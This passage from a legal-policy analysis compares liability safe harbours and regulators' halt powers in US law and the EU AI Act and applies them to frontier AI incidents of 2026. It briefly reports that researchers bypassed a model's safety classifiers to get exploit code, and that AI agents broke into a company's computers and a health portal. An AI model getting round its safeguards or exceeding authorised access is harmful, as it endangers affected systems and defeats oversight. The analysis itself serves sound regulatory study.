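The EPA also "retains the authority to order an entity to correct a violation" in less than 60 days if faster correction is feasible and necessary to protect the public. The Audit Policy is only guidance on settling penalty claims and gives companies no rights they can enforce against the government. It does not limit the agency's emergency powers, including the 60-day orders under the Clean Air Act, and victims can still sue the polluter.

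By 1 October 1999, about 670 organisations had used the original 1995 version of the policy to disclose actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities, and the number of disclosures had risen every year. In the EPA's survey of users, 88 per cent said they would use it again. That is weak evidence of cleaner air or water, because the survey covered only companies that had chosen to report. A 1995 survey by the accountants Price Waterhouse is a little more informative. More than half of the companies that responded said they would do more auditing in return for lower penalties, though saying so did not commit them to it.

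*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), an academic assessment of the policy, compared the violations that companies disclosed with those that the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. Its main criticism was that the disclosed violations were typically minor and more often involved paperwork than emissions. By 2000 the EPA had never refused anyone relief because of serious harm or imminent danger. This is probably because companies seldom disclosed their worst violations, for which they could expect no reduction in penalties, though the agency may have been lenient.

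Several states offered companies more protection than this. Some made internal audits secret, even from courts, and some gave companies immunity from penalties if they reported and fixed a violation. The EPA opposed both, arguing that secrecy keeps investigators and victims from learning what went wrong, and that immunity prevents states from punishing serious violations properly.

The EPA had some leverage, because states need its approval to run many federal environmental programmes. *Statement of Principles*, a 1997 memo by Herman, Perciasepe and colleagues, told regional officials what to check before approving a state that had an audit-immunity law. The memo presumed that such a state must still be able to "obtain immediate and complete injunctive relief". The state also had to be able to recover penalties for serious harm, imminent danger, repeated violations and disobedience of orders.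 According to the EPA, it worked successfully with states to resolve problems with these laws, and its April 2002 list of them marked the ones that states had corrected.

"Immediate and complete" would be a good test for AI safe harbours too. Texas's HB 149 would probably fail it because of its sixty-day cure period. Congress could let states offer any relief from penalties, provided an urgent order never has to wait for a cure period to end.

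The rule on illegal gains would also be easy to apply to AI. A developer that saved $30 million by skipping a required safety test could owe that money even if its later conduct qualified it for relief from punishment. The voluntary-discovery condition is less suitable, because the FRONTIER Act would make audits compulsory for the largest developers, and violations found in a compulsory audit would not qualify for relief. A larger difference is that a polluter has usually broken a known limit, while the developer of a dangerous model may have broken no rule, so there would be no penalty to reduce.

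### Nuclear accidents and reactor shutdowns

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when electricity companies were unwilling to build reactors without a limit on what an accident could cost them. The act caps what the industry has to pay the public after a nuclear accident and requires it to arrange the money in advance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), each large plant must carry the most liability insurance it can buy, currently $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, the operators of all 95 large reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor.

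Together the two layers provide about $15.5 billion, or about $16.3 billion with a 5 per cent surcharge. The industry owes nothing above that sum. The U.S. Code's *Indemnification and limitation of liability* commits Congress to take "whatever action is determined to be necessary" to compensate the public fully, but the act does not specify where the money would come from.

In exchange for the cap, operators give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation. Victims do not have to prove that the operator was careless, and the operator cannot defend itself by blaming them. They may have to wait for payment, though, because no reactor owes more than $24.7 million a year towards the shared layer, and collecting the full amount would take more than six years.

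The cap protects an operator even if its own carelessness caused the accident, unlike a safe harbour that requires good practice. The shared layer also weakens the link between causing an accident and paying for it. In a $10 billion accident, insurance would pay the first $500 million and each of the 95 reactors would owe $100 million. An operator with a single reactor would therefore pay the same whether the accident happened at its own plant or someone else's, although it would also lose its plant if the accident happened there.

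Sharing liability costs gives every operator a reason to care about the others' safety. Ball's plan to revoke a negligent certifier's licence has a similar aim. It is unclear whether AI companies would respond to that incentive by pressing each other to be safe or by hiding problems from outsiders.

Reactor safety depends mostly on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses each reactor and can modify, suspend or revoke the licence. Its rule on orders, in the eCFR (the online code of federal regulations), allows an order to take effect immediately if public health or safety requires it or if the violation is wilful. The liability cap gives an operator no defence against such an order.

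The NRC used this power at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. On 24 March 1987 it heard that operators were sleeping in the control room, and a week later it ordered the one reactor still running to shut down within 36 hours. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) records that control room staff had periodically slept or neglected their duties for at least five months, and that managers knew or should have known. Stello (1988) told the commissioners in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* that staff had also read unrelated material and played video games on duty. Nobody had been hurt, so there was no one to compensate and the liability cap was irrelevant.

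The NRC dealt with punishment separately. It had fined the company $200,000 in June 1986 after operators withdrew a control rod out of sequence, but that fine did not prevent the trouble that followed. After the shutdown, the NRC fined the company another $1.25 million, the largest fine since it gained the power to issue them in 1969, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*. This probably cost the company far less than losing the plant's output for two years.

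The plant could not restart until the NRC had approved a plan for running it properly. According to a 1989 memo filed with Stello's paper, the company replaced managers from the shift level up to the chief executive, hired about half of the new ones from outside and began promoting people for performance instead of seniority. The inspectors saw no serious obstacle to a restart by then, but they worried that the company might become "tunnel visioned" and neglect other problems while it fixed this one. In April 1989 the commissioners voted 3 to 0 to lift the order, the Los Angeles Times reported in *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

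An AI halt order could have the same side effect. If the order names one flaw, the developer will assign its best people to it, so whoever decides whether to release the model should test for other dangers too.

Peach Bottom's operator had broken the rules, so the case is a weaker comparison for a compliant developer. A closer one came in March 1979, when the NRC ordered five reactors to shut down because the engineers who designed their pipes had used a faulty method to calculate earthquake stresses. Earlier checks had missed the error, and the NRC stopped the reactors even though their operators had followed the approved designs.

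The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* accuses the NRC of inconsistency for closing Peach Bottom over sleeping staff in 1987 but treating a similar problem leniently in 2007. There was some reason for the difference, because the 2007 case involved security guards, who were less able to cause or prevent a reactor accident. The liability cap applied in both years, so it cannot explain the change.

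There is no good test of whether the cap made operators less careful, because all commercial reactors in the United States have had it since 1957. No accident has cost more than the first layer of insurance. The most expensive, at Three Mile Island in 1979, led to payments of about $71 million. Critics call the cap an unjustified subsidy, and the Fukushima disaster shows why they think it is too low. Media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service put damage to the Japanese public at more than $90 billion, while the cap for a similar American accident involving three reactors would be $47.8 billion.

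The best feature to copy for AI is money set aside before any harm occurs. Raising enough would be much harder, though, because there are far fewer frontier developers than reactors. Five developers would each have to commit $3 billion to match the $15 billion that 95 reactors provide. Insurers would also struggle to price the risk, and victims might be unable to show which model had harmed them.

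A shutdown is also easier to enforce at a reactor. Inspectors know where the reactor is and can see whether it is running, whereas a developer's weights may be on computers in several countries. Peach Bottom's owner could rebuild its management during a two-year closure and still have a valuable plant, but a frontier model could be obsolete after a halt that long. The government should therefore be able to test a repaired model and lift the halt quickly. The FRONTIER Act would encourage this by setting a 14-day limit for answering a request for rescission.

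### Emergency medicines

The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act of 2005, or PREP Act, gives the strongest relief of the four. Once the Secretary of Health and Human Services issues a declaration for an emergency product such as a pandemic vaccine, the companies that make and distribute it and the people who administer it are immune from nearly all claims for loss. Claimants can sue only for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury, and they must prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The immunity that the FRONTIER Act would give IVOs follows this model closely.

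The PREP Act also contains the broadest saving clause. Its immunity provision does not limit any "right, remedy, or authority" that the United States or its agencies have under other laws. Those authorities include the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) power to authorise an unapproved product, or a new use of an approved one, during an emergency. The FDA can revise or revoke the authorisation if the product no longer meets the criteria or if public health or safety makes that appropriate, without having to show wrongdoing.

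In March 2020 the FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, two malaria drugs, for some hospital patients with Covid-19. It revoked the authorisation on 15 June, after further evidence indicated the drugs were unlikely to work and their benefits no longer outweighed risks such as heart problems. The FDA did not accuse the manufacturers of wrongdoing, and it did not need to decide whether any patient had a legal claim.

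One provision governs when a halt can lead to a manufacturer losing its liability protection. If a manufacturer's conduct falls under the FDA's rules, a court cannot treat it as wilful misconduct unless the government has brought an enforcement action over it. Revoking an authorisation because of wilful misconduct counts as an enforcement action, but revoking it because of new safety data does not. A manufacturer can therefore accept a no-fault revocation without inviting lawsuits. An AI law could copy this by stating that a halt order is not evidence of fault. A developer would then have less reason to fight the order in court while its model was still dangerous.

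An AI law should not copy this rule, because it makes a victim's right to sue depend on officials deciding to act. If the government never investigates a manufacturer, even a family with strong evidence of deliberate wrongdoing cannot sue.

Congress provided a federal fund, the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program, for people who are seriously injured and for the survivors of those who die. Such a fund makes immunity fairer only if injured people can get money from it. Claimants normally have one year after receiving the product to apply, and the programme has paid only a small fraction of those who applied over Covid-19 products.

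The reasons for the immunity apply only weakly to frontier AI. During a pandemic, the government wants companies to produce a new medicine quickly and asks the public to take it, so it can reasonably accept part of the legal risk. But developers release most frontier models to earn money, on a schedule they choose. Immunity might suit a model that the government had urgently requested, perhaps to defend hospitals during a wave of cyberattacks, but this would not justify it for ordinary products.

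The FDA also examines each product before authorising it, whereas the FRONTIER Act would not require a developer to get permission before releasing a model. Revoking an authorisation makes a drug harder to obtain, but it cannot recall doses patients have already taken. Downloaded model weights pose the same problem, and people can also copy them.

The immunity did not prevent the FDA from withdrawing products. In April 2021, the agency revoked the authorisation for using bamlanivimab, an antibody treatment, on its own, after new variants had become resistant to it. Whether manufacturers took less care because of the immunity is much harder to tell, since competing products had the same protection and the FDA set the testing requirements for all of them.

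### What the four have in common

| Law or policy | Relief given | Power kept | Who pays victims | How a firm loses the relief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 512 | No damages, costs or other payments for users' infringement | A court can order blocking or the closure of accounts | The infringing user, if the copyright owner can find them | It learns of infringement and fails to act, or keeps repeat infringers as customers |
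| EPA Audit Policy | 100 or 75 per cent off the punitive part of a penalty | The EPA can order quick correction and use its other powers | The polluter, through ordinary lawsuits | It reports late, repeats a violation, disobeys an order, or causes serious harm or danger |
| Price-Anderson Act | A cap of about $16.3 billion per accident | The NRC can suspend a licence and shut a reactor | The plant's insurer, then all large reactors; Congress decides on the rest | Carelessness does not end the cap |
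| PREP Act | Immunity from nearly all claims for loss | The FDA can revoke an authorisation | A federal fund, for serious injuries and deaths | Its wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury |

All four keep a power to stop, but they protect it in different ways. Section 512 makes an exception to the relief it grants, then narrows that exception. The PREP Act has a general saving clause, while the Audit Policy reserves a specific power to order corrections. Price-Anderson relies on separate licensing provisions that its liability cap does not affect. For AI, a general saving clause would be the simplest to write, but it would preserve only powers that exist elsewhere, and American AI law so far has no dedicated power to halt AI systems.

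The NRC, EPA and FDA could also build on permits, licences or authorisations that firms already needed, whereas frontier developers need no such permission. Perez notes that Executive Order 14,409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, expressly declines to authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Congress would therefore have to either create a free-standing power to halt, as section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would, or start licensing models.

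These laws also show that a regulator can approve a firm and still keep the power to stop it. The NRC licensed the Peach Bottom operators and then shut the plant, and the FDA revoked authorisations it had granted a few months earlier. The EPA also has both roles, since it decides which companies deserve a discount and can order them to correct a violation. A regulator may still hesitate to act against a firm it has approved, because doing so can mean admitting its own mistake. Nobody knows how often this happens, since agencies seldom keep a public record of the orders they considered and decided against.

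## How the EU AI Act treats compliance, fines and withdrawal

The older American laws each pair one kind of relief from liability with one or two powers to halt an activity. The EU AI Act contains several of each, and compliance affects each remedy differently. A company that follows recognised practice may avoid a fine or pay a smaller one, but the act does not protect it from damages, and an authority can still make it withdraw a dangerous product.

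The act has separate rules for AI systems and for general-purpose AI models. A model is essentially a set of weights, and a system is a product, such as a chatbot, that uses a model. Lawmakers designed the act for systems and added a section on models after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, as the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains. National authorities supervise most systems. The European Commission's AI Office supervises models, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

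### Testing without the risk of a fine

A regulatory sandbox lets a company develop and test an AI system under official supervision for a limited time before putting it on the market. Under Article 57, the authorities cannot fine a company for infringing the act if it keeps to the plan it agreed with them and the terms of participation, and follows official guidance in good faith. According to the wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 57*, authorities responsible for other laws cannot impose fines under those laws either if they helped to supervise the system and gave guidance. A company that tested a diagnostic tool on patients' records with the data protection authority's help could therefore be protected from privacy fines too.

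A participant in a regulatory sandbox stays liable under EU and national law for any damage that the experiment causes to other people, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*. If the diagnostic tool missed a patient's tumour, the patient could sue the provider even though nobody could fine it. WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union's AI Act* (2024) explains that the authority can also suspend the testing, temporarily or permanently, if there is no effective way to reduce a significant risk. Because this power depends on the risk, a company can lose permission to test even if it has kept to its plan.

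In a sandbox, the authority tells each participant in advance what good practice requires, which avoids a common problem with safe harbours. But sandboxes take up a lot of officials' time. According to a World Bank study of financial technology, cited in the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026), extra administrative work and a lack of resources could outweigh the benefits. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of July 2026 usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives member states until August 2027 to have a sandbox running.

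The Omnibus also lets the AI Office open an EU-level sandbox for systems that a developer builds on its own model. A frontier developer could in principle test a new chatbot there, although smaller firms would have priority. It is unclear whether the sandbox's relief from fines would cover a fine over the underlying model, because the sandbox rules concern systems and a separate article governs fines for models.

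### Systems that comply but still present a risk

The European Commission's *Article 82* applies when a national authority evaluates a high-risk AI system and finds that it complies with the act but still presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest. A system is high-risk if it has a listed sensitive use or is a safety component of certain regulated products. The authority must require the company to take "all appropriate measures" to remove the risk, and it can set a deadline. The company must correct every affected system it has made available in the EU, including those outside the country that found the problem. The Commission reviews the national measure and decides whether it was justified.

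Article 82 does not mention restriction, withdrawal or recall. Article 79, which covers systems that break the rules, provides for withdrawal and recall, according to the official summary in the European Commission's *Article 79*. A company's argument that lawmakers left these measures out of Article 82 on purpose seems weak where nothing milder would work, because the authority has to make sure that the system no longer presents the risk.

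A company that follows a harmonised standard (an official European technical standard) is presumed to meet the act's requirements. This could help it avoid a fine, but it is no defence under Article 82, because that article applies only to systems that already comply.

Article 82 may have little practical effect for some time. The Omnibus postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, including those that define which systems are high-risk. The postponement lasts until December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for systems in regulated products. An authority probably cannot use Article 82 against a system before those rules apply to it. The article also does not cover general-purpose models, so an authority needs other powers to stop one.

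### From an information request to a recall

*Article 91* of the act lets the Commission begin by asking a model's provider for documents and information, with or without an informal dialogue first. If the answers do not show whether the provider complies, the AI Office can evaluate the model after consulting the European AI Board, which represents the member states. *Article 92* also allows an evaluation to investigate "systemic risks at Union level", particularly after an alert from the act's scientific panel, even if the AI Office does not suspect that the provider broke a rule.

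Systemic risks are large-scale harms from the most advanced models. Help Net Security lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The Commission can appoint outside experts and request access to the model, including its source code, to investigate these risks. Before that, the AI Office may choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards.

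Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can then ask the provider to comply with duties such as documentation. If the evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can also ask the provider to reduce that risk. The most drastic option is to ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

Only a request to reduce a risk expressly depends on an evaluation of the model. The Commission can request a withdrawal without first evaluating the model or finding an infringement, as long as the request is "necessary and appropriate". The measure that would cost a developer most therefore has the loosest written test. A court would probably still expect strong evidence for a recall, because EU law generally requires official measures to be proportionate.

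The AI Office may hold another structured dialogue before the Commission requests a measure. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that there are "no further grounds for action". This could be the quickest outcome for both sides, since the provider keeps its model on the market and the Commission can enforce the commitments.

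A "request" sounds voluntary, but a provider that ignores one can face a fine, so in effect it is an order.

### What following the code of practice is worth

The Commission can fine a model provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider with €10 billion of turnover could owe up to €300 million, and €15 million is the maximum only for companies with turnover below €500 million. To impose a fine under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It must also share its preliminary findings with the provider and let the provider respond. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

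The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI describes how developers can meet their duties under the act. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, while X signed only the chapter on safety and security and Meta did not sign. Providers can show that they comply by relying on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. But the Omnibus states that such codes have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Signing the code therefore gives a company less help in showing compliance than following a harmonised standard does.

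Following the code can still help a developer avoid a fine, because it provides evidence that the developer met its duties and makes negligence harder to show if the developer fell short. If the Commission imposes a fine, it must take the developer's commitments under the code into account when setting the amount. Article 101 sets no percentage reduction, unlike the EPA's Audit Policy, which sets one of 75 per cent, so a developer cannot calculate in advance how much signing will save.

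Article 101 mentions the commitments a provider has made but not whether the provider kept them. The Commission could presumably reduce the fine if a developer kept its commitments and treat a broken commitment as making the infringement worse. The same rule applies to every fine under the article, including one for ignoring a request to withdraw a model. A developer could therefore ask for credit for its commitments under the code even after defying the Commission, though the seriousness of its refusal should count for far more. The rule would have been better if it excluded such fines, as the EPA's policy excludes violations of an order.

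Nothing in Article 93 allows a developer to block a withdrawal by citing the code of practice. The developer could argue that its safeguards make the withdrawal unnecessary, but the Commission would have to consider only whether those safeguards work against the danger in question, and signing the code would not prove that they do.

Binding commitments come closer to blocking a withdrawal. If the Commission has declared that it has no further grounds for action, the developer could argue that the case is closed. New evidence of danger should be enough to reopen it, but Article 93 has no rule to that effect. The Omnibus included such a rule for AI systems that a developer builds on its own model. It placed these systems, with some exceptions, under the AI Office's supervision. The AI Office may therefore have stronger powers over a chatbot built on its maker's own model than over the model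 itself.

| | General-purpose model | System built on the provider's own model |
|---|---|---|
| Reopening a case closed by binding commitments | No rule in Article 93 | Possible if the facts change materially, the company breaks its commitments or its information was wrong |
| Inspecting the company's premises | No rule in Articles 92 and 93 | Possible, sometimes with a court's permission |
| Penalty for ignoring a corrective measure | A fine | A fine, plus daily payments until the company obeys |

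The daily payments can reach 5 per cent of the company's average daily income or turnover. For the developer with €10 billion of turnover, that is about €1.4 million a day, or €41 million over 30 days. If withdrawing its chatbot from the EU would cost it €40 million a month, the payments alone would roughly cancel the gain from keeping the chatbot on sale, and a fine would add to the company's costs.

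For the model, the Commission would have to rely on the fine. If it imposed the maximum of €300 million, the developer would profit from defiance only if it could keep its European business going for more than seven and a half months. The Commission could presumably fine it again for continuing to refuse, but would have to repeat the hearing first.

### The compliant developer in the EU

Suppose the compliant developer from the earlier example signed the code and sells its model in the EU, where it counts as a model with systemic risk. The researchers who connected the model to new tools and found it could help with cyberattacks report this to the scientific panel, which alerts the AI Office.

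The AI Office asks the developer for its test records, which are easy to supply because the code required most of them. They show that the developer followed the code but never tried these tools. The AI Office then evaluates the model to investigate the systemic risk. Its outside experts repeat the researchers' work and get the same result.

In the structured dialogue that follows, the developer offers to disable the dangerous tools for everyone except vetted security firms. If the experts' tests show that this works, the Commission can make the offer binding and leave the model on the market. If the experts can get around the restriction, the Commission can ask the developer to restrict the model further or withdraw it. The developer's record under the code would not prevent either request.

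On these facts, the Commission has little basis for a fine. Because the developer used the best tests available, it would probably not have infringed the act, and even if it had, it would not have been negligent. If it then kept selling the model after a request to withdraw it, the Commission could fine it for that refusal alone. A hospital that criminals had attacked with the model's help could still sue in a national court, where the developer's compliance with the code might count as evidence of care.

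The outcome would be less clear if the developer had used the model only internally, because the act mainly covers models on the EU market. The Institute for Law & AI describes the act's application to internal models as uncertain. Withdrawing a model from the EU market would not stop its developer from running it in an American data centre. The emergency order in the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, could cover development and internal use.

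### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, a year after they started to apply. It sent its first formal requests for information later that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

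One set of questions concerned safety and security, including independent evaluations and how providers monitor their models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. According to Mondaq, another set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. By number of companies, much of this first round therefore concerned copyright and transparency rather than dangerous models.

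On 11 September, a journalist asked the Commission about incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission was also building secure test environments so that it would not have to rely only on what providers told it.

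As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced a request to restrict, withdraw or recall any model, or a fine on any model provider. It may still have acted privately, since a structured dialogue could lead a developer to change its model without a public decision. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), he argues that an order to stop using a system until the company proves it complies could hurt the company more than a fine.

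### Speed, thresholds and evidence

Critics wanted the Commission to act sooner. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, complained of Europe's "silence" after the July attack on Hugging Face. Before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, researchers and civil-society groups urged it to use them early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of those groups, said the first three to six months of enforcement would probably shape the approach for years.

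The complaint about silence is a little unfair, since the Commission could not yet use its powers when the attack happened. But the act sets the Commission few deadlines, and Article 93 has no emergency procedure. The time limits in the Omnibus are generous. If a national authority asks the AI Office to act against a system the Office supervises, the Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

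The Commission could move much faster than this, because it can skip both dialogues and request a withdrawal without an evaluation. Whether it would is partly a political matter. After the Commission fined Google €890 million under another digital law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Recalling an American frontier model would probably provoke a stronger reaction. It would help if the Commission had an explicit power to restrict a model for a few weeks while the experts tested it, since a temporary measure is easier to justify on incomplete evidence.

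The threshold for reporting incidents is also uncertain. Providers of the most capable models must report "serious incidents", but the definition was written for AI systems rather than models. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringements of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Because "property" seems to mean physical objects, a cyberattack that only exposed data might not count. The Commission's guidelines and the code both extend the duty to serious cybersecurity breaches, but the Institute for Law & AI points out that neither is binding.

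Under this definition, the compliant developer might not have to report the researchers' discovery as a serious incident, because nobody has yet used the model to cause harm. The Institute for Law & AI proposes that providers report near misses that show a material increase in systemic risk. The developer would then have to report the discovery, giving the AI Office evidence while it could still prevent an attack.

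The AI Office also depends heavily on providers for information. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the office but not an earlier incident at RubyGems, a registry of software packages. The office can get some of the missing information from employees, who can report a provider anonymously through a secure inbox, and from companies that build products on a model, which can complain about its provider. Individuals and organisations can use a general complaints tool, but Help Net Security notes that it excludes complaints about the duties of model providers. An outside researcher who found a dangerous flaw would therefore have to contact the AI Office or its scientific panel in some other way.

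The Institute for Law & AI suggests a safe harbour for reporting, similar to one in aviation, that would protect providers from sanctions over incidents they disclose. The code already specifies that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. In a milder version of the safe harbour, the AI Office would treat providers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, much as it has promised "increased trust" to those that follow the code.

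Relief of this kind would fit the act well, because it would reward developers for supplying the evidence that the Commission needs to decide on a withdrawal. It should cover fines only and, like the EPA's policy on pollution, exclude incidents that officials found before the developer reported them. The guidance should make clear that a report never limits the Commission's powers under Article 93. Some developers would still keep quiet, since a withdrawal could cost them more than the fine they would avoid by reporting, so the AI Office would still need whistleblowers and its own tests to find what developers did not report.

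## What each remedy could do in the incidents of 2026

In June 2026 the US government forced a developer to withdraw two models that were not known to have harmed anyone. In July another developer's agents broke into a company's computers, and the company had to stop them itself. An AI system had gained access to an Australian government health portal in June, but the government did not hear of it until September. At the time, no American agency had a dedicated power to halt a dangerous model, and no federal safe harbour protected AI developers. The rest of this section is about what either remedy would have changed.

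### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they were the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce. From then on it needed a licence to let any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, use either model. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. The order applied "until further notice" and came with a threat of criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s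 letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, described the bypass as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon" and said that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic considered the bypass narrow and the flaws minor.

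Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company's later tests gave some support to its view of the danger. Every other model it tried, at least eight in all and some much less capable, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. However, the company ran these tests itself and had a great deal to gain from the result.

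Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds cited in the letter. The first allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second allows a licence requirement where an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The second ground is an odd basis for the order, because the order also covered the citizens of every American ally.

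A more basic difficulty was that someone who uses Fable 5 online sends prompts and gets answers but never receives the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is probably not a "release" of technology under the export rules. The government could reply that a foreign company might use enough answers to train an imitation. But the rules already exclude the machine-readable form of a program from this kind of control, even though an engineer could laboriously reconstruct the original code from it.

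The Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing controls did not cover it. Rozenshtein still considers the legal framework plausible on its face.

No court decided the question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside, The Next Web (2026) reported. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The halt most clearly hurt customers like Legion. More than 100 cybersecurity researchers also objected that it was hampering their defensive work, Cybersecurity News (2026) reported.

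On 26 June the government allowed approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, after finding that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests.

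*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three further conditions. Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models. According to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026), Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed "to adhere to its commitments".

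The last of these terms mixes up two remedies. Halting Fable 5 because its developer is uncooperative about a later model would penalise the developer's conduct, since that conduct does not make Fable 5 more dangerous. A safe harbour from civil penalties would protect a company much less if the government could punish it by halting its product instead.

### What a statute would have changed in June

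A safe harbour would have made almost no difference, because nobody was suing or fining Anthropic. The company would probably have met any recognised safety practice then in use, since Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the release. The most useful protection would have been against claims by customers who lost service because Anthropic obeyed an order, but Legion sued the government, not Anthropic.

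The bills for halting models would have changed more. Under the FRONTIER Act, Lutnick would have had to find an imminent catastrophic risk. A technique that revealed minor flaws seems far from meeting that standard, unless the government knew something it has not disclosed. Anthropic's argument that rival models could do the same might not have helped the company under the bill's rule on public information.

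Lutnick would also have had to explain in writing why he skipped the notice period, tell Congress by 15 June, and say what would end the order. He could have restricted hacking-related uses instead of use by foreigners, which would have matched the order to the danger and left most customers unaffected.

No court would have reviewed the order under the FRONTIER Act either, because the halt lasted only 18 days and a provisional order can run for 45. Under the proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation, the government would have had to go to court by the evening of 15 June. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have needed a judge's approval before the halt could begin. Most disputes of this kind will probably end in a negotiated return, so review that starts only after six weeks may rarely happen.

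### Licensing by letter

Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order stating that it did not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. It set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers could share models with the government up to 30 days before release. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The broader release came after the administration approved it in July.

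Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing without a law. OpenAI could have refused the request, but it had just seen the government take its competitor's best models off the market. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau that issued the June letter, told a House committee that developers now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary route (S&P Global, 2026).

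Kessler also confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the letter, because this kind of letter does not need their review. He said the bureau had acted on the government's own evaluation of the risks. The administration has not published the framework it reportedly finished in August, so developers cannot check its decisions against a standard.

Secrecy makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that names its own party's national committee as a "trusted partner" before an election and leaves out the other party's. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, and the center accepts that the June order may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

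Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* more modestly suggests that the department publish the nature of the threat and the steps that would remove it. This would also help anyone drafting a safe harbour, because a private letter without reasons gives the next developer nothing to comply with. Under an ordinary licensing system, applicants at least learn what good practice is, and a legislature could attach relief from liability to it.

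### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

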